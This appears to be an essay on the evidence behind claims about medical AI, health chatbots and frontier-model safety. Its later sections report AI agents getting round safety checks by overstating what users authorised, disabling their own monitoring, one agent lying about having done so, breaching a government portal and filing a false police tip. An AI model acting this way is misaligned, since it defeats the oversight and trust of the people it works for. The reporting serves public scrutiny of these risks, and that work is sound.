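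Registration probably explains part of the fall in successful heart trials, because it removes a known way of producing false successes, but nobody can say how much. How well it works also depends on when researchers register. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, note that many trials were still unregistered, or registered late, a decade after the journals' rule. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials that journals on digestive and liver disease published from 2017 to 2021. Researchers had registered 312 of them, but 63 of those late, so only 69% of the 362 met the rule. The registration rate did not improve over the five years.

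Registering a trial does not guarantee that its results will be made public. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) reported that most registered cancer trials remained unpublished. Similarly, only 12 of the 34 AI devices with a registered trial had results posted in the registry.

### Three tests of a real requirement

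The history of registration suggests how to tell a requirement that changes practice from one that only adds documents. Naming the outcome in advance matters because the trial can then fail. A public registry lets people who gain nothing from the result compare it with what the researchers promised. The rule has force only when a journal turns away researchers who broke it, and the journals that printed late-registered trials did not do so. A requirement for evidence about a medical AI product can be judged in the same way:

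1. The product can fail it.
2. Someone without a stake in the product judges the result.
3. Failure has consequences for the maker.

| Requirement | Can the product fail? | Who judges? | What follows failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a drug works, since 1962 | Yes | The FDA, with outside experts for the older drugs | The maker cannot sell it, or must eventually stop |
| 510(k) test data for an AI device | Yes, usually on accuracy | The FDA, from the maker's data | No clearance |
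| Registration of a trial | Yes, if registered in advance | Anyone who compares the registry with the paper | Journals can refuse the paper, but often don't |
| Evidence for advertised health claims | Yes | The Federal Trade Commission | The company must drop the claim |
| Model cards, until December 28, 2026 | No, as there is no minimum accuracy | Any hospital that reads them | Nothing, unless a hospital decides not to use the tool |
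| Joint Commission guidance on AI | Yes, if the hospital sets a pass mark | The hospital | Nothing for accreditation |

The requirement to prove that drugs work does best on the three tests, and it is the only one of these measures that removed products already on the market. Model cards fail the first test, and whether they pass the other two depends on their readers, so even a widely read card could only have worked indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission's rule does well on all three tests but reaches few companies, because the agency has to choose which ones to pursue.

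A requirement can pass all three tests and still measure the wrong thing. The FDA had the power to refuse Annalise-AI's chest X-ray software, for example, but it accepted a bench timing as evidence of faster triage. The tests also leave out cost, so requiring a large trial of every product would easily pass.

Two national screening programmes show how these choices work in practice. Germany has begun lung cancer screening in which centres must use software to detect and measure nodules. Van Leeuwen, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, says there is little guidance on how much evidence is enough, so each hospital has to devise its own way of evaluating and buying a product. A weak product would then be rejected only by hospitals that happen to test it well. The Netherlands is preparing to use AI in breast screening and plans to test products centrally under strict protocols before buying any, with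 quality checks afterwards. The programme, not the maker, will judge the products, and a maker whose product fails will miss out on a national contract. Van Leeuwen adds that AI will take longer to reach Dutch patients at scale.

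## Health claims made for general-purpose AI models

The radiology products in those counts each do a specific job, and their makers had to satisfy a regulator before selling them. Many people now take their health questions to general-purpose chatbots. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. That July, its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* put the number at more than 300 million. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots, cites a survey by the health policy group KFF in which 41% of adults who used chatbots for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

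### Sold without device review

Companies sell consumer chatbots without device review. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee them, and quotes a health department spokesperson who wrote that the agency has not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. This appears to conflict with UpDoc's 510(k) letter of December 2025, unless the department classifies UpDoc's language model differently. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper covers devices, so it would affect a chatbot only if the agency decided that the chatbot was a device.

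OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment makes that less likely. In July the company added that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and that people should check important information and discuss medical decisions with their provider. OpenAI also defends ChatGPT by saying that doctors help improve it. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 example responses by June 2026.

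But the January announcement also promised "support that people can trust" and said that doctors had shaped how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician. Deciding how soon someone needs care, and where, is called triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots triage millions of people regardless of their disclaimers.

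### Exam scores and graded conversations

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had beaten the pass mark on questions from the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. This claim has the same weakness as a similar one Babylon Health made in 2018. An exam question contains all the relevant facts and usually a list of possible answers, and a worried patient supplies neither. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it instead cited HealthBench, a test it had published in 2025, and contrasted it with "exam-style questions".

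HealthBench consists of realistic health conversations. For each one, doctors wrote a list of things that a good reply should include or avoid, and gave each item a number of points. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks the reply against the list, and the score is:

score = points earned ÷ maximum points available

Suppose a reply can earn 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining why and 5 for asking about medicines. A reply that leaves out only the ambulance scores 50%, the same as one that mentions only the ambulance. The average score over thousands of conversations can therefore rise while a few dangerous omissions remain. Using a model to grade the replies seems to be a smaller problem. The Decoder reported that OpenAI found GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

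Scores have risen quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3, according to OpenAI. Doctors could improve the answers of the models available in September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 did better than doctors.

In 2026 OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version for American health professionals (The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists the scores:

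| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 (xAI) | 36.1 |

A score of 43.7 does not mean that doctors get most health questions wrong, because about a third of the conversations came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest ones by a factor of 3.5. If "hardest" means hardest for the models, this selection put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI's results call for caution because it built the test and ran it on its own products, but two rivals' models also matched or beat the doctors. Newer models have since beaten all of these scores. OpenAI reported in July that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on the same test, and it has since released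 GPT-6.

The evidence suggests that the best models now write better answers to health questions than doctors do when both work only from text. OpenAI's June 2026 comparison supports this with a different method. One group of physicians wrote answers, and another group compared them with the models' answers. Across 3,500 responses, the reviewers rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model at the time, above the physicians' answers and found that the model missed warning signs less often.

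OpenAI's safety figures are harder to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that OpenAI's physician advisers tried the product in 6,924 conversations before launch and rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate. About 28 responses, or one in 250, did not get that rating. At that rate, a doctor who asked ten questions a day would get such a response about once every five working weeks and would have to notice it, which a patient is less likely to do.

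OpenAI also says that the rate of health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. Its announcement did not give the rate itself, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%. With billions of health messages a week, even a rate of 0.029% would mean hundreds of thousands of answers with possible errors. The count also comes from automated monitors, so it leaves out any errors they miss, like the error rate that Pieces Technologies advertised.

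### Published cases and simulated records

Microsoft made the boldest claim about diagnosis in June 2025, in an article called "The Path to Medical Superintelligence". Its researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises. The doctor or AI starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price, before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case and releases only what the doctor or AI requests.

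Microsoft's MAI-DxO directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, challenge each other and watch the cost. Running on OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, while 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20%. It also spent about 20% less on tests than the doctors did. A more expensive setting reached 85.5%. On its own, o3 was nearly as accurate as the 80% version, but its tests cost more than three times as much, so Microsoft's main contribution was to reduce the cost of testing.

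The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were generalists working on cases that the journal had chosen to challenge specialists, and they could not use search engines or ask colleagues. More importantly, every patient in the set had a disease notable enough to publish. Most people who visit a doctor's surgery have minor complaints, and this test cannot show how often the system would send them for unnecessary scans. OpenAI has since replaced o3 several times, and a current model would probably diagnose more of these cases, but that would still not show how often it would send people for scans they don't need.

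By November 2026, the claims had moved from answering questions to doing clinical work. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, describes OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on simulated tasks from a doctor's electronic inbox. In one task, the model read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafted instructions on ibuprofen and cast care for a clinician to approve. Reviewers rated 99% of 325 tasks clinically safe. Physicians rated the model very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments.

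If 99% of 325 tasks were safe, about three were not. With a sample that small, the true rate of unsafe work could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.7%. For a clinic with 100 such tasks a day, that range runs from one unsafe draft every five days to nearly three a day. The clinician who approves the drafts is meant to catch the unsafe ones, but the test did not measure how carefully a tired doctor reads the last of 100 drafts.

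### An outside test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, tested ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch. They wrote 60 short descriptions of patients, half with only symptoms and history and half with test results or vital signs as well. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the problem, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to reach. That gave 16 versions of each description and 960 responses. Three physicians decided the right level of care from clinical guidelines. In half of the descriptions only one level was right:

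| Correct advice | Responses | Share that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |

The product did well on moderately urgent cases but poorly on minor complaints and emergencies. Most of its errors on minor complaints were cautious and did little harm, since it suggested a routine appointment and never an emergency visit. In 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), it told people to see a doctor within a day or two when they needed to go to a hospital immediately.

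That 52% became the best-known result of the study, but it rests on only two illnesses. In a separate analysis, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies. The numbers for all six are:

| Emergency | Responses | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

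Counting all six gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Both figures depend on which illnesses the researchers picked, so neither is the general rate at which ChatGPT Health missed emergencies. In the table, the product recognised emergencies with a familiar pattern and failed when the danger was that the patient would get worse. In the asthma case, its response noted the early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

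ChatGPT Health was also inconsistent about when it displayed a banner with a crisis line. For one 27-year-old who had thought of a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line.

The test required a single choice from four levels, which is not how people use a chatbot, and a free conversation might have produced more hedged advice. It was also run at only one point, in early 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 Instant in May and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and it says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. A simple check would be to run the same 960 prompts on the current model.

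### From a good answer to a helped person

A sepsis alarm can be right and change nothing, because the doctor had already ordered antibiotics or because nobody answered it. A chatbot's answer has to get past similar obstacles:

share of people helped = share given the right answer × share of those who follow it × share of those who would otherwise have done worse

HealthBench and exam scores measure something close to the first term, under favourable conditions because the questions are already well written. A randomised study led by Oxford researchers, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, measured the first two terms together. Nearly 1,300 people in Britain each imagined being in one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, and had to name the likely cause and decide where to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in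 the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

When given the written situations directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, or at most 36% as often. They chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Some users left out important symptoms, and others did not adopt the right suggestion when a model gave it. If users still named a relevant condition only 36% as often as the model, a perfect model would raise their rate by only about two percentage points.

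Newer models have overtaken all three in the Oxford study. GPT-4o scored about half as high as o3 on HealthBench, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for missing details, which were one of the study's main problems. So the 34.5% probably understates what people would achieve now. But the evidence for that improvement comes from doctors grading written replies, which does not show whether an anxious user answers the chatbot's question or understands the advice. Triage tests often leave out this exchange too. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), for example, gave each chatbot one message containing everything relevant to the decision.

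A study on the Google Health app suggests better design can close part of the gap. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either a basic chatbot or one of two versions that guided them step by step through preparing for an appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more complete than the basic ones, better suited to each patient's circumstances, and about as safe. Users of the guided versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. They answered the survey straight after the conversation, so the study can't show whether their appointments went better.

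Doctors don't always benefit from a model's accuracy either. In an American trial published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with GPT-4 and half with their usual references. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% and 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors had little training with it, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is better evidence of how people take advice than of what models can do today.

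The strongest result in favour of these tools comes from Nairobi, where Penda Health runs clinics. Penda worked with OpenAI on a tool that used GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. They gave it to randomly chosen clinicians and followed 39,849 real patient visits at 15 clinics in 2025. Outside physicians reviewed a sample and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The warnings came without the clinician having to ask, which avoids the problem the Oxford users had in describing their symptoms.

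It is less clear whether the patients fared better. Afterwards, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference that small would require about 24,400 patients in each group, more than Penda had. OpenAI also helped run the study, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it. Even so, the study comes closer to outcome evidence than anything else the makers of general models cite, and its result is much more modest than the claim "four times as accurate as doctors".

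### The state suits over ChatGPT

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and the complaints contain long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims for a harmful product. The states also say it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

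The complaints that eight U.S. states have filed against OpenAI deal largely with children, suicide and violence, but they also list dangerous medical advice among the harms. The states accuse OpenAI of releasing one model after another without enough safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers. They rely on state consumer protection law, as Texas did against Pieces. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works and strengthen user protections.

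OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack. It added that "no system can be perfect" and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The reply addresses the charges about children but not the one about medical advice. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the complaints may predate it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states answer that the current version may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media says that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

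No court has ruled on the allegations in these complaints. Individual cases can show that ChatGPT sometimes gives bad advice, as David Watkins's tests did for Babylon's app, but they can't show how often. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a private suit from July, alleges that GPT-4o gave a man with dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure inaccurate advice over several hundred messages. The complaint can't show how many users with similar symptoms got good advice, or how many would have fared worse without a chatbot.

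The states may not need an error rate to win, because the central question is whether OpenAI's statements misled people. But the rate would help a court judge how misleading they were. OpenAI has the data, since its monitors flag possible factual errors in health conversations and it must know the figures it used to calculate the 71% fall. If the suits reach discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the states could ask for those figures.

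## Safety claims made by developers of frontier AI

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI developers, make much broader claims than that a chatbot gives good health advice. When they release a new model, they claim there is an acceptably low risk that it will help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or will itself act against people's intentions. As Epic did with its first sepsis alarm, the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and reports the results. The Michigan researchers could check Epic's alarm by counting missed cases of sepsis, but nobody can check a claim about catastrophes by counting them.

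### What developers claim

Developers make safety claims mainly in two kinds of document. In a safety framework, a company states which dangers it will test for, which results would concern it and how it would respond. In a system card, which it publishes with a new model, it reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. The two names cover one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives Mythos, which has looser safeguards, only to people and organisations it has vetted. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company commits to testing its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk. These were its main judgements:

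| Danger | Anthropic's judgement | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one | Its own tests, with "some uncertainty" |
| Automated AI research | Low risk | The model remains well below the company's own researchers |
| Alignment (whether the model does what people intend) | Low risk of catastrophe, previously "very low" | Recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests |

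A rating of "low" is harder to check than an AUROC because it comes from an argument, not a count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with parts blacked out, sets out eight claims behind the alignment rating. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, for example by carrying out a hidden task. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Outsiders can judge whether the reasoning is coherent, but they can't rerun it to get a number.

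The card includes results that might put off buyers, which would be surprising if Anthropic were complying only on paper. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When used inside the company, it sometimes got around safety checks by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic estimates that this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and says the model was trying to finish the user's task. If staff generated ten million outputs a day, that rate would allow up to 1,000 cases a day. Like Pieces Technologies' error rate, the figure leaves out whatever the monitors missed. Anthropic also found that the model was among its best at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

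### Who runs the tests

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Its best-known outside tester is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests. Anthropic did not pay for this work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. In the ranking of evidence for medical AI, METR's assessment would fall between a test on the developer's own data and external validation.

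METR's work also supports only part of the card. Its agreement with Anthropic covers automated AI research. In its summary for another September model, Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) wrote that it had not tried to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess alignment. An outside test therefore supports the second row of the table, but METR's summary does not independently support the third.

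Tests can also be too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran an earlier model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. To show that a model is not dangerous, a developer needs a test that the model fails, whereas a pass can be enough to show that a model is useful. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range that would worry the company, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model seemed to have reached the test's ceiling and the test used simulated people.

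The version that outsiders test may differ from the one on sale. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23. The model went on sale on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). After the Duke scandal, the Institute of Medicine asked researchers to lock a model before validating it. A frontier developer that locked its model before outside testing would have to delay the release or give its testers less time.

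#### The missing pass mark

A safety threshold is of little use unless the developer says beforehand which result would cross it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major system card, raises this problem with the November card. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, 16 people used Mythos 5.2 to work on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of them said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model probably fell short of the threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it.

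Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision on automated research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by up to 3 times. In the August risk report, Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer that can revise its own thresholds has the same freedom as a researcher who chooses a trial's main outcome after seeing the results, although a revised threshold may be clearer or stricter than the old one.

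#### What outsiders can check

Once Fable is on sale, anyone can test it without the patients' records or hospital cooperation that Epic's critics needed. But outsiders can't test the version without safeguards, which Anthropic uses to measure some of the dangers, or read the monitoring logs and the blacked-out parts of the risk report.

Even a test that anyone can repeat may not measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored dozens of models on general ability using standard benchmarks, then checked how closely their safety test results followed those scores. Results on many of the safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, followed ability closely, so a developer could present ordinary progress in ability as progress in safety. On a test of dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse. Those models are now obsolete, and developers have since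 added tests that don't simply reward ability. For example, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than the less capable Opus 5 on Anthropic's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Later work has focused more on whether models can tell when they are being tested.

### The incidents of 2026

The closest this field has come to a trust shock is a series of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Most involved agents, models that use a computer to carry out tasks on their own. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of these agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*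 (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

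Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

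Outsiders exposed the medical scandals at Theranos, IBM and Epic, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic published most of what the public knows about these incidents, though sometimes late. The incidents also did little known harm. They show that agents can break out of their limits, but not how often this happens. Incident counts are also no basis for ranking companies, because a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them all will appear worse than one that doesn't look.

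#### What changed afterwards

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, then the company's strongest model on general sale, "very low". By September the company rated the risk from the new Fable and Mythos "low" and gave the incident disclosures as the reason. In October it also changed its practice by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, though outsiders can't easily confirm this.

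The US government's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report rogue behaviour, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December it got six companies to agree on dates for safety controls meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened in the incidents.

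The incidents can't have prompted the main state laws. California passed its law in 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed that state's law on July 6, 2026, two months before Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach. Legislators in some states acted on frontier AI before a disaster, which was not the case with drugs.

### The duties now in force or coming

#### California

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It can put this information in a system card, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity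 Integration Center, which accepts these summaries and incident reports, promises on its submission page to keep them confidential, so the public won't see them.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. This is closer to a rule against fraud than a rule against overclaiming. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban would not apply to Anthropic's "very low" rating in July, because nothing suggests that the company was insincere, although it thought two months later that it had been too confident. The ban probably would not have applied to Epic's accuracy figures either. The Federal Trade Commission's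 rule on health claims goes further, because sincerity is no defence.

A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* makes the opposite complaint, that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Quinn Emanuel's advice to take care with verifiable metrics suggests that companies do respond to such rules by saying less. Developers must still publish a framework and a report with each model, which limits how little they can say but doesn't stop them from being vague.

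California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and allows only the state's Attorney General to sue. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

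SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but this requirement would probably not have covered most of the 2026 cases. According to Mayer Brown (2025), such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A false tip to the police fits neither description, though the OpenAI agent that denied weakening its monitoring comes closer to the second.

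#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its threshold for a catastrophe is 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with 50 in the other two states' laws.

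Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Advocates had sought this requirement in the other two laws and failed to get it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

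The auditor must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may expect to lose next year's contract after reporting too many problems.

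#### The federal accord

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework for these reviews is confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it, since outsiders otherwise cannot tell what a model has to pass.

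SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made a separate set of promises in the White House accord of September 2026. On December 3 they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They will also have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to the Reuters report carried in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

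#### The three tests

A real requirement, judged by the history of drug approval and trial registration, is one that can be failed, that someone without a stake judges, and that has consequences. The frontier duties compare as follows:

| Duty | Can a developer fail it? | Who judges? | What follows failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own thresholds | Yes, but it does not always name the failing score | Anthropic | Anthropic decides what safeguards to add |
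| SB 53 in California | Yes, by breaking its own framework, missing a report or misleading people | The Attorney General, who has no routine way to check | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act in New York, from January 2027 | Yes, by not publishing a framework or not reporting an incident in time | The Attorney General | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Annual audits in Illinois, from January 2028 | Yes, because the auditor must explain every deviation | An auditor whom the developer hires, then the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
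| White House accord | Only by missing a date, until the companies set standards | An auditor whom the developer hires | Nothing, because the accord is voluntary |

Illinois has the strongest law of the three states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts its independent verification with the California and New York laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves. But the Illinois audit assesses the company rather than the model. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, and a developer could fully comply with a weak framework. Michael Power described the same focus on the organization in British auditing.

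### Proposals for better audits

Several researchers have proposed audits that would test developers' claims. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's answers to their questions. An auditor who can also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it can look for dangerous abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. They also want auditors to see the developer's documents, data and internal test results. This access would address the problem METR had with Mythos 5, whose upper limit it could not find, but it does not guarantee that an auditor will find everything.

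Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should verify developers' safety and security claims using secure access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would show readers how thorough the audit was. Under the accord, "external auditor" could mean anything from a firm that reads policies to one that tests the models.

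Neither proposal removes the problem of who pays. After Enron, Congress concluded that auditors needed a board to inspect them, and a similar body could license auditors of frontier AI or assign them to developers. It would need people who understand frontier models, few of whom work outside the companies. MultiState estimates that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise and infrastructure that Illinois will need.

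The six companies' contracts will soon give some evidence of the accord's effect. Contracts that let auditors test unreleased models, read incident logs and publish findings without the company's approval would go further than any state law now in force. If the contracts cover only a review of written policies, the accord will have produced compliance only on paper, as sociologists expect.

### Where the medical comparison fails

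Outcome evidence, the top of the medical ladder, is out of reach for the worst risks. A hospital can count patients who died of sepsis, but there have been no catastrophes on the scale that the state laws define from which to calculate a rate. Even a long clean record would reveal little. Suppose that each of the six companies in the accord has the same yearly chance of causing such a catastrophe. The chance that ten years pass without one is:

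(1 − yearly chance)⁶⁰

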